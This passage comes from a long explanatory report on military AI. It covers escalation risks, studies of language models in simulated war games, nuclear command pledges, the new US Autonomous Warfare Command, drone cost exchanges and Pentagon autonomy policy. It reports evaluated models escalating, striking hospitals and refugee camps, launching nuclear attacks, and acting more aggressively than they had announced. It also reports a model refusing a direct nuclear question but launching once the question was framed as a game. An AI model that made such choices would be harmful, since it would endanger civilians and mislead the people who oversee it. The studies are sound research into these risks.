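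Commanders approved all these rules in advance, and each is a defensible precaution on its own. Neither government decided to start a battle. If a duty officer takes ten minutes to reach a counterpart by phone, the missile will have hit the ship long before they speak.

The two sides may also misread each other's signals. A boat that turns away could be retreating or moving to a better firing position. When a human captain holds fire under provocation, the other side can take it as restraint, but a machine that holds fire may have failed to detect anything. After an attack, the victim can't tell whether an officer ordered it, a program followed a rule, or something broke.

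In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers had 13 days to argue, exchange messages and change their minds. Stock exchanges deal with fast automated selling by halting trade for everyone at once, but rival armed forces have no shared body that could halt both sides' weapons. Each side could delay its own weapons' response, but it may then lose its ships if the attack is real.

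Automation can also calm a crisis. Better sensors give fewer false alarms, and a government that can see no attack is coming has less reason to strike first. Losing a machine also creates less pressure for revenge than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But governments may send drones into places where they would not risk a pilot, which makes incidents more likely. In the strait, the first loss kills no one, but A's automatic response puts 200 lives at risk.

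In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation, reported on a war game in which human players fought a hypothetical conflict in East Asia with forces that included many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also suspected that machines would be worse than people at recognising an opponent's attempt to de-escalate. This was a single game, and people had to imagine how the machines would behave, so it shows how such escalation could happen but not how likely it is.

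### Do language models escalate?

Language models let researchers run many more war games, with the models choosing the moves. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first large experiments. In each game, a single model played eight imaginary nations for 14 days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to be safe and follow instructions. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios, or 150 games in all. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no incident.

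Every model escalated at first, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, and GPT-4-Base in about 7 per cent. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

The study's main measure can be misleading. It scores each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, then adds up each nation's scores for each day. In the scenario with no incident, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama-2-Chat 4.4, although GPT-4 used no violence and Llama-2-Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher largely because it took about three times as many actions. A commander choosing between them would care more about the rare nuclear attacks than about the average score.

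Elbaum and Panter argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that such results have caused too much alarm. They repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Asking it to think privately about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, cut the score by up to 48 per cent. The nations took about six nuclear actions between them in ten games with the original settings, and none with the de-escalation prompt.

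These precautions are useful and easy to add. But the researchers tested only one model and did not measure whether the nations still achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have looked like a success. If fewer than 50 extra words can make a model much more peaceful, a careless or aggressive instruction can probably have the opposite effect.

### Comparing models with human experts

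People might have escalated in the same games, so a model's record is hard to interpret without a human comparison. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, they decided when US forces could fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the teams had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, with 80 simulations for each configuration.

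GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The results were mixed, though people often cite the study as evidence that models are more aggressive than experts. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the new weapon select targets automatically.

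When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the president's three priorities, which were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, it became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. The researchers also had each model write out a discussion between six advisers. The advisers hardly ever disagreed, so an officer who used such a model to hear both sides of an argument would usually get only one. Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist, or every adviser as an aggressive sociopath, made no statistically significant difference to the decisions.

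The experts' choices were not necessarily right either. The researchers designed the game to have no best answer, and the experts knew that nobody would die.

### Strikes on hospitals and refugee camps

The law of war provides a clearer standard than human behaviour in a game, because some attacks are unlawful whatever the strategy. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted the design used by Rivera and colleagues to measure which targets a model chooses. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 games, ten in each of three regions. Each game involved six nations and lasted 14 turns. The 30 available actions included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

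| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with at least one strike on a civilian target | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Civilian targets struck per game | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Dual-use targets struck per game | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |

Six nations taking three actions a turn could take 252 actions in a game, and about 42 of these would have been strikes on civilian targets if chosen at random. All three models therefore avoided such targets most of the time, but not reliably. In games where a model attacked any civilian target, it attacked about five on average, so violations seem to cluster. Dual-use strikes can be lawful, so their number does not measure how often the models broke the law.

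Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks. The average rose from 16.5 per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This suggests that a model's first recommendation in a crisis doesn't reliably predict what it will recommend after days of fighting. Half the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged violence, and no people played the game for comparison.

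### A tournament of nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in a tournament of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what they intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the opponent's cities. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, but half of them ended well before then because one side had already won.

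Payne also simulated accidents. Each time a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the action would become more extreme, and the opponent was not told that this was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games reaching the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
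| Games reaching all-out nuclear war | None | 1 | 2, both by accident |

The count of wins excludes three games in which a model played a copy of itself. At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. That figure slightly overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons, because it also includes threats to destroy cities, which Payne ranks above a limited strike.

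None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, even when they were losing. Nuclear threats seldom worked, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. At low levels of conflict, Claude usually did what it had announced, but it often went further once the stakes rose. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won most of its games.

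In GPT-5.2's two all-out wars, accidents escalated attacks that it had tried to limit. In one, it chose several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into an attack on the enemy's cities. Some passages in the paper describe these wars as GPT-5.2's own choice, but only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war.

Payne recorded accidents in 86 per cent of the games, even though any single action was unlikely to cause one. If every nuclear-level action has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one accident in 20 such actions is 88 per cent. Real forces may be much more reliable, but a long crisis gives them many more chances to make a mistake.

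### How far the results carry over to real crises

Payne's scoring rewards escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. Threats against cities earn much less until someone has used a nuclear weapon, which gives both sides a reason to use one. The models did not see the numerical scores, but they could see how territory changed after each turn. Nuclear attacks wear down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths have no effect on who wins. Refusing to make concessions is therefore partly a good strategy under these rules.

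The instructions also encouraged escalation. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the briefing told both leaders that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, some about national survival, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5.2's change was due to the deadline. No people played these games, so the tournament can't show that the models were more willing than human leaders to use nuclear weapons.

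Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision, whether to launch a nuclear strike in the last round of a game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, and under the rules launching would win without retaliation. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English prompt, telling it to write out its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while telling it to reason in Japanese gave a rate of 37 per cent. Five of the models launched in most runs regardless of language.

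*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios with different countries in the leading role. The models chose between fixed options and gave about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers, so models will choose restraint when the rules don't penalise it.

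All three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results:

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Reached that level in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country for at most 12 to 20 turns, depending on the scenario | Reached that level in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent, in English | Make one final move against a defenceless rival | 100% of runs |
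| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | At most 1.9% of answers |

The rows measure different things, but the results vary too widely to call GPT-5.2 generally peaceful or aggressive. Answers to the same question can also vary. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, reordering the options each time, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A staff officer who asked once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again.

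Models may also behave differently when the prompt implies that nothing is at stake. Rivera and colleagues told the models they tested that their actions would have real consequences. Touchent presented the decision as an academic game because several models refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike. If a model refuses a direct question but launches in the game, the fictional framing is probably at least part of the reason. The companies have also released newer models since these tests.

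There is no public evidence that any state lets a language model decide whether to go to war. Armed forces want models to help prepare such decisions, and already use them in targeting software such as Maven. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, an American project to have AI agents, supervised by a person, draft operations plans and test them in simulated war games. The US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were due to use it first.

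A model that only drafts plans can still influence the outcome. If it offers a commander three military options and leaves out a concession that might end the crisis, the commander may never consider that concession. Staff could reduce this risk by writing their own options first, then asking several models the same question repeatedly and in different words. This would take longer than accepting the first answer, but a government deciding whether to start a war should usually have a few hours to do it.

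### Human control over nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such joint statement by the United States and China. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it doesn't provide for inspections. Even with inspections, a government could hardly prove that its command software contains no automatic launch function.

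In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike, and no law requires anyone else to agree. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023, which Rivera and colleagues mention, would have required human control over launches, but it did not become law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 made it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The policy does not limit how much a president may rely on AI before giving the order.

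By August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) had promised some form of human control, according to Jensen and colleagues. The other two are Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. The law does not specify whether a machine would launch the missiles or officers would follow standing orders.

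A government may also see an advantage in giving up control. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because people had less control over them. A leader who can't call off the retaliation can't back down out of fear, but also can't stop it if the alarm is false.

The pledges cover the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. If software detected an attack, judged it real and drew up the possible responses, a president who picked one within five minutes would still satisfy them. Perimeter would also satisfy them, because officers in a bunker make the final decision. The United States has long tried to confirm satellite warnings with radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor cannot by itself produce a convincing alarm. If a single AI system interpreted the data from both,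 one software error could make them appear to agree.

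## The US Autonomous Warfare Command and the claim that autonomy will decide wars

The promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons do not cover drones. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the United States would create an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would buy drones and other robots in bulk and prepare forces to fight with them. Hegseth thinks these machines will overturn "the assumptions that have governed warfare for decades". Some enthusiasts go further and expect autonomy to decide who wins. They make separate arguments about speed, numbers, jamming and the danger of falling behind a rival, and the evidence for some of these is much better than for others.

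### What the command is for

The Autonomous Warfare Command would be the American military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston's *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026). Such commands normally fight with units that the Army, Navy and other services have recruited, trained and equipped. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that Hegseth wants this one to have "service-like authorities", so it could do some of that work itself. The nearest model is Special Operations Command, which has its own budget for specialised equipment.

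A temporary team called Project Agincourt is to build the command within a year. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who took leave from running the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. His deputy is Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed unmanned boats and aircraft. Hegseth named the project after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen helped beat a larger French army, though *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) points out that France went on to win the war.

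The memo, which West and Strasiser issued on 30 November, sets these dates:

- By 4 December 2026, send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on robotics career fields.
- By 31 December, consult Congress about the powers the command needs, including powers to buy equipment.
- By 7 January 2027, nominate the first permanent commander, a four-star officer.
- By 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can start doing part of its job.

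The memo describes the command's mission as building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange". This concerns supplying drones and adapting them quickly, not how much a drone may decide, and the command could achieve all of it with drones whose pilots choose every target.

Congress has not yet agreed. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed allowing, but not requiring, the Pentagon to create a similar command. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported that a four-star general would lead it. The command would have authority to test equipment and limited authority to buy it directly from the market, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Officials said Ukraine and Russia, which have both set up separate unmanned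 forces, had influenced the idea.

If Congress does not legislate, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. That would let work begin, but a secretary cannot delegate powers he does not have or spend money that Congress has not approved. The Army has already created its own autonomy command, according to *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026). Each service will also set up a component of the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

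Money is the larger problem. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million. Nearly all the new money depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass with a simple majority, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reported in October that the command's start-up money also depends on such a bill, whose passage was in doubt. According to MeriTalk, a congressional committee's ordinary defence bill gives the group $1 billion, which is less than 2 per cent of the request but more than four times what the group had before.

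### What became of Replicator

The Pentagon had tried to buy cheap autonomous systems quickly once before. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, launched Replicator to field thousands of them within two years. Hicks wanted machines that were "small, smart, cheap, and many" to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The programme cost roughly $1 billion over two years.

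By the deadline in August 2025, the military had received hundreds of systems, not thousands. According to press reports, some were unreliable, some were too expensive or too slow to make, and the Pentagon struggled to find software that could direct drones from different companies together. Receiving hundreds in two years was still fast for a department that often takes a decade to field a weapon. The Pentagon then moved the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

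One congressional official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Replicator had influenced the Senate's proposal because it raised the question of how to "force generate" such systems, which means turning equipment into trained units that a commander can use. Drones add little to an army without operators, mechanics and spare batteries. This is a good argument for some kind of new organisation, whether or not autonomy is decisive.

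Deliveries have since increased. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a summary of the department's announcement, says that a later programme, Drone Dominance, sent thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for the war with Iran. That figure does not measure what the systems achieved.

### Faster decisions

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned theorist, described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the cycle faster keeps changing the situation before its opponent can respond, so the opponent acts on old information. Using AI to speed up the cycle should help most against moving targets, because a missile launcher that leaves after 40 minutes is safe from an army that needs an hour to strike it.

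The benefit of removing human approval depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose a strike takes 100 minutes: 60 to find and analyse the target, five for a commander's approval and 35 for the missile to arrive. If software cuts the analysis to one minute, the strike takes 41 minutes, and removing the approval as well cuts it to 36. Those last five minutes would matter only if the target left between the 36th and the 41st minute.

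Munitions stocks and intelligence also limit what autonomy can achieve. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* praises American forces' tactical excellence in 2026 but says the year's operations exposed "the insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks". Software that proposes ten times as many targets is of little use to a force that has already run short of missiles, unless it also picks better targets.

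A force can also run out of targets. When the American commander in the Middle East reported in July that the target list for Iran was mostly exhausted, O'Connor compared this to remarks by General Curtis LeMay about Korea and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld about Afghanistan, neither of whom had AI. Faster processing cannot locate a launcher that no sensor has detected, and it leaves less time for someone to notice that a listed target is a school.

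### Cheap mass and Lanchester's square law

Advocates of large drone forces often appeal to a mathematical result that Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published during the First World War. Suppose two forces shoot at each other and every unit destroys enemies at a fixed rate. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are still shooting. If A and B are the numbers left, and a and b are the rates at which one unit on each side destroys enemies, then:

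dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its numbers, which gives the square law its name. The numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more and spreads the enemy's fire over more units.

Take 200 drones against 100 of equal quality, each destroying one enemy every ten minutes on average:

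| Minutes | Larger side | Smaller side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 | 191 | 80 |
| 2 | 184 | 62 |
| 3 | 179 | 44 |
| 4 | 175 | 26 |
| 5 | 173 | 9 |
| 5.5 | 173 | 0 |

The difference between 200² and 100² is 30,000, and its square root is about 173, the number of drones the larger side has left. It therefore loses about 27 drones while destroying all 100 of its opponent's. To fight to a draw, the smaller side needs drones four times as effective, because 4 × 100² equals 200².

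Real battles break most of the square law's assumptions. The law requires every unit to be within range of every enemy, to know where the survivors are, and to switch to a new target at once. It also leaves out terrain, reinforcements, retreat and ammunition. If both sides fire blindly into areas, the smaller side needs to be only twice as effective, because a larger force also gives random fire more to hit. The square law fits the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945 reasonably well, but it fits the daily losses at Kursk and in the Ardennes badly.

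The law also fits attack drones poorly, because most of them explode on their first target and cannot attack a second. They behave more like shells than tanks, so doubling their number only doubles the hits. If guidance software raises the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent, as the estimates from Ukraine suggest it can, 100 drones with the software score 75 hits and 200 without it score 30. Quality can therefore make up for numbers much more easily than under the square law.

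Even if the side with more drones would win, that would be an uncomfortable argument for an American command, because China makes most of the world's small commercial drones and could probably expand production faster. Small drones also have short ranges, so the United States would have to carry its own across the Pacific before it could use them.

### A cost exchange with real prices

Cheap drones can still exhaust a defender. CSIS estimated in 2025 that a Russian Shahed attack drone costs about $35,000. The US Army's budget for fiscal 2025 put the price of a PAC-3 MSE, the newest Patriot interceptor, at about $4 million. If an attacker sends 100 Shaheds and the defender fires one interceptor at each, the attack costs $3.5 million and the defence costs $400 million, or about $114 for every dollar the attacker spends.

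The attacker's cost per drone is uncertain. Leaked documents suggest that Iran first charged Russia about $193,000 per drone, which would cut the cost ratio to about 21 to one. The supply of interceptors may matter more than their cost. The manufacturer delivered roughly 600 in 2025, so six such nights would use up a year's production.

The ratio can also reverse quickly. Ukrainian companies now sell interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars. If each costs $3,000 and the defender needs two per Shahed, stopping the same attack costs $600,000, about a sixth of what the attacker spent. The comparison should also include what the defender would lose. A defender who has nothing else should fire the $4 million missile at a drone that would otherwise destroy a $100 million radar.

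The Shahed's advantage in this exchange is its low price. An ordinary one flies to coordinates that a person entered before launch and does not choose a target. Autonomy helps the defender if it lets a small crew guide many interceptors at once, though an operator can still authorise each one, as in the system Ukraine has tested near Kharkiv.

### Weapons that work without radio

The best-supported argument for autonomy is that it helps weapons work despite jamming. Terminal guidance already lets Ukrainian and Russian drones finish attacks that would otherwise fail. Jamming would be a worse problem in the Pacific. Modern War Institute's *DoD 3.0* describes Chinese weapons that can strike 3,000 kilometres away and Chinese systems that can jam American satellites. It criticises many decision cycles for still putting "traditional, human-in-the-loop processes" first.

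That makes autonomy useful, but such an advantage rarely lasts once the enemy has studied it. In July 1943 British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped strips of foil that blinded German radar, and the RAF lost 12 of 791 aircraft on the first night. The Germans changed their equipment and tactics, and in March 1944 the RAF lost 95 of 795 aircraft in a raid on Nuremberg.

An enemy can counter camera-guided drones with smoke, decoys, netting and interceptors. It can also copy the software, or capture a drone and learn how it identifies targets. If both armies have terminal guidance, each recovers the hits it had lost to jamming, and neither necessarily gains an advantage.

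### Fear of falling behind, and what Chinese strategists write

Some supporters of autonomy think it is worth pursuing because it might win wars and a rival could develop it first. In April 2026 Hegseth told Congress that the United States must build both the best expensive drones and "the attritable swarm", meaning drones cheap enough to lose, and must be able to defeat such drones "ahead of our adversary", DefenseScoop reported.

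Chinese leaders have given Americans reasons to worry. China's 2019 defence white paper says that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In his report to the Communist Party's 2022 congress, Xi Jinping promised to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Chinese military writers use the term *zhinenghua*, usually translated as "intelligentized", for the stage they expect after mechanised warfare and warfare built on information networks. They think armed forces would then use AI in everything from logistics to command, and that the side with better algorithms would understand the battle sooner.

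Elsa Kania, an American specialist who works from Chinese texts, collected many of these arguments in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). The title comes from the Chinese army scholar Chen Hanghui's idea that at some point machines will fight too fast for humans to follow, and people will have to leave more of the decisions to the machines. Kania also quotes General Liu Guozhi, then head of the Chinese military's science and technology commission, who warned that those who do not disrupt will be disrupted. Hegseth makes nearly the same argument about China.

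China also has its own reason to want machine advice. Its army has not fought a major war since 1979, and its own press has complained for years about officers who cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. Leaders who distrust their commanders' judgement may find software that recommends a plan more attractive. The software could also be more dangerous in the hands of those commanders, because they would be less likely to notice a bad recommendation.

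*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews 59 Chinese-language articles by military and defence-industry experts. These experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and AI that commanders could not trust, and many thought China was behind the United States. The articles date from 2017 to 2022, so China may have solved some of these problems since, but the experts' doubts make it hard to treat Chinese doctrine as proof that intelligentized warfare works. American and Chinese planners each cite the other's programme as a reason to hurry, but neither programme is evidence of how autonomy performs in battle.

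### Why the way an army fights may matter more

The political scientist Stephen Biddle made the best-known case against technological explanations of victory in *Military Power* (2004). He argues that results depend mainly on force employment, meaning how an army uses what it has. Troops can survive very lethal weapons if they disperse, hide, move in small groups under covering fire and defend in depth, but troops who do none of this die quickly even against older weapons.

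Biddle compares battles that technology alone explains poorly. In March 1918 German infantry broke through the British lines with hardly any tanks. In July 1944, at Goodwood in Normandy, the British had more than 1,000 tanks and a huge bomber force, but gained only a few miles against a deep German defence. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser adds a case that numbers also explain poorly. By his count, Germany invaded France and the Low Countries in 1940 with about 2,400 tanks against about 4,200 Allied ones. Under the square law, the German tanks would have needed to be three times as effective to draw. They were not, but the Germans concentrated them where the French were weak.

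Lanchester's arithmetic shows why concentration helps. If 100 units can fight 200 as two separate groups of 100, the first fight is a draw, and the larger side finishes with 100 survivors instead of the 173 it would have if all 200 fought together. AI that helps a commander find a chance to fight a divided enemy could be worth more than another hundred drones.

Advocates of drones can point to Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan beat Armenian forces in 44 days in 2020. Its Turkish and Israeli drones contributed enormously by destroying tanks, artillery and air defences. But Azerbaijan was also much richer and better equipped, many Armenian positions had little concealment, and infantry on foot took the town whose fall ended the war.

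In a 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Biddle argued that the war in Ukraine did not look like a revolution, because losses were high but in line with those of the world wars. Germany, for example, lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of that year. His figures now need updating, because by 2025 Ukrainian officials attributed most battlefield casualties to drones, and dispersing is harder when a camera can follow a single soldier. His broader point was that armies adapt, and those that adapt better do better. Hegseth made a similar point when he announced the command, saying that "Ukraine’s lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars" and stressing the ability to adapt.

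### A fast campaign and no settlement in Iran

The war with Iran is the largest test so far of whether AI-supported strikes produce victory. The United States had Maven and controlled much of the air. Strikes on the first day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and by early April American forces had hit 13,000 targets.

Admiral Cooper of Central Command said the United States had achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region, according to The Washington Institute. He may be right if success is defined that narrowly. But Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a large share of the world's oil passes. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) reports that President Trump declared the deal complete when the two governments signed a memorandum in June, but Iran kept striking and began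 charging ships tolls.

The Irish Times' *No progress in talks aimed at reviving interim Iran-US deal* (2026) reported that talks to revive the deal were making no progress by August. On 18 November, Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026) described negotiations as frozen, with an American naval blockade still in place. On 24 November, while Qatar was trying to restart talks, Iran ordered further closure of the Strait of Hormuz, according to Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (2026). O'Connor wrote on 26 November that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

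Shuker and Milburn attribute this to preparation. From 2005 the Revolutionary Guards developed what they called a mosaic defence, in which local commanders can keep fighting after headquarters and leaders are gone. Iran could therefore still threaten shipping after losing its supreme leader. American doctrine also values subordinates who act on their commander's intent, but in Shuker and Milburn's view Iran followed that principle while Washington "pursued a list of targets". By delegating to human officers, Iran gained the ability to act without contact with headquarters, which is one of the benefits people claim for autonomous weapons.

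The war had cost about $29 billion by May, not counting repairs to more than a dozen damaged bases, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. That is about $2.2 million for each of the 13,000 targets, although the total includes the cost of defending bases and ships.

Steven Feldstein, the former official who worried about review times, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said targeting software maximises the number of promising targets and does not assess whether hitting them will achieve anything politically. Commanders could ask the software which strikes would make it hardest for Iran to close the strait, but they would first have to think of the question. Two officials involved in the early planning said the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to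 close it.

Others think the campaign failed because it stopped. The Jerusalem Post's *Why did Donald Trump stop when Iran could have been defeated?* (2026), an opinion article, discusses the retired American general Jack Keane's view that Iran could have been beaten. Nobody can rule this out, but it is harder to believe given that the target list was mostly exhausted by July. Continuing would have meant finding different targets or sending ground troops, and more speed would not have provided either.

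The stalemate counts against the claim that a large lead in AI-supported targeting is enough to decide a war, because Iran had nothing comparable and still did not settle. AI may still have been useful, since without it the United States might have lost more aircraft or taken months to do the same damage.

### What would show that autonomy is decisive

A weapon is decisive if one side wins because of it and would not have won by spending the same money on something else. Counts of targets, deliveries or users cannot show this. Project Agincourt plans to judge itself by how quickly a problem at the front gets a solution that forces can use in quantity, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Its leaders add that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". Speed is a better measure than paperwork, but a team could deliver drones very quickly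 and still have no effect on a war.

Ukraine could run a more informative test. It could choose ten of 20 similar brigades by lot to receive drones that find their own targets, and give the other ten the same value in piloted drones and artillery shells. If the first group held more ground with fewer losses after six months, when Russian troops had had time to adapt, that would be strong evidence of a lasting advantage. An advantage that disappeared after six weeks would suggest a temporary effect like the one at Hamburg. Commanders may refuse to assign weapons by lot during a war, but new equipment seldom reaches every brigade at once, so analysts could make a rougher comparison between brigades that receive it earlier and later.

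Evidence about whole wars will be weaker, because armies with advanced drones often also have more money, better intelligence and stronger allies. The most persuasive case would be one in which a poorer side used autonomy to beat a richer side that had competent troops and its own drones.

### Does the value depend on removing human approval?

Most of the military advantage of autonomy does not depend on letting machines choose targets. A cheap drone costs the same whether or not a person picks its target. Terminal guidance defeats jamming in the last few hundred metres, after a pilot has chosen the target. In the 100-minute strike, the commander's approval accounted for little of the delay. Even Jack Shanahan, who first ran Project Maven, told a conference in June that a human must remain the "final decider", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

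The size of a large swarm is a smaller obstacle to human approval of targets than it seems. If 300 drones find 60 possible targets in ten minutes, and an officer needs 30 seconds to judge each picture, three officers can keep up. If judging each picture properly takes five minutes, the force needs 30 officers. That is a lot of people, but far fewer than the 300 pilots it would need to fly the drones individually.

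The officers can do this only while the pictures reach them. Removing approval helps most when a drone has to search for a moving target where no link is reliable, such as a missile launcher hundreds of kilometres inside jammed territory. A commander can then let the drone attack without approval within limits on area, target type and time, or have it return or destroy itself if it cannot get permission. The number of real targets that escape because approval is required would have to be weighed against the number of wrong targets that the drones would otherwise have hit. No armed force has published either figure.

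## US rules on human judgement and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US military would need approval from several senior officials before using a drone that searched for missile launchers in territory where signals are jammed and attacked them by itself. After that, neither US law nor Pentagon policy would require anyone to approve the drone's individual attacks. The AI company Anthropic had a stricter limit in its terms of use, and in early 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a national security risk after it refused to drop the limit.

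### What the directive requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons and situations. American diplomats have defended the same standard at UN talks in Geneva. An officer can meet the standard by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon, without seeing the target it hits.

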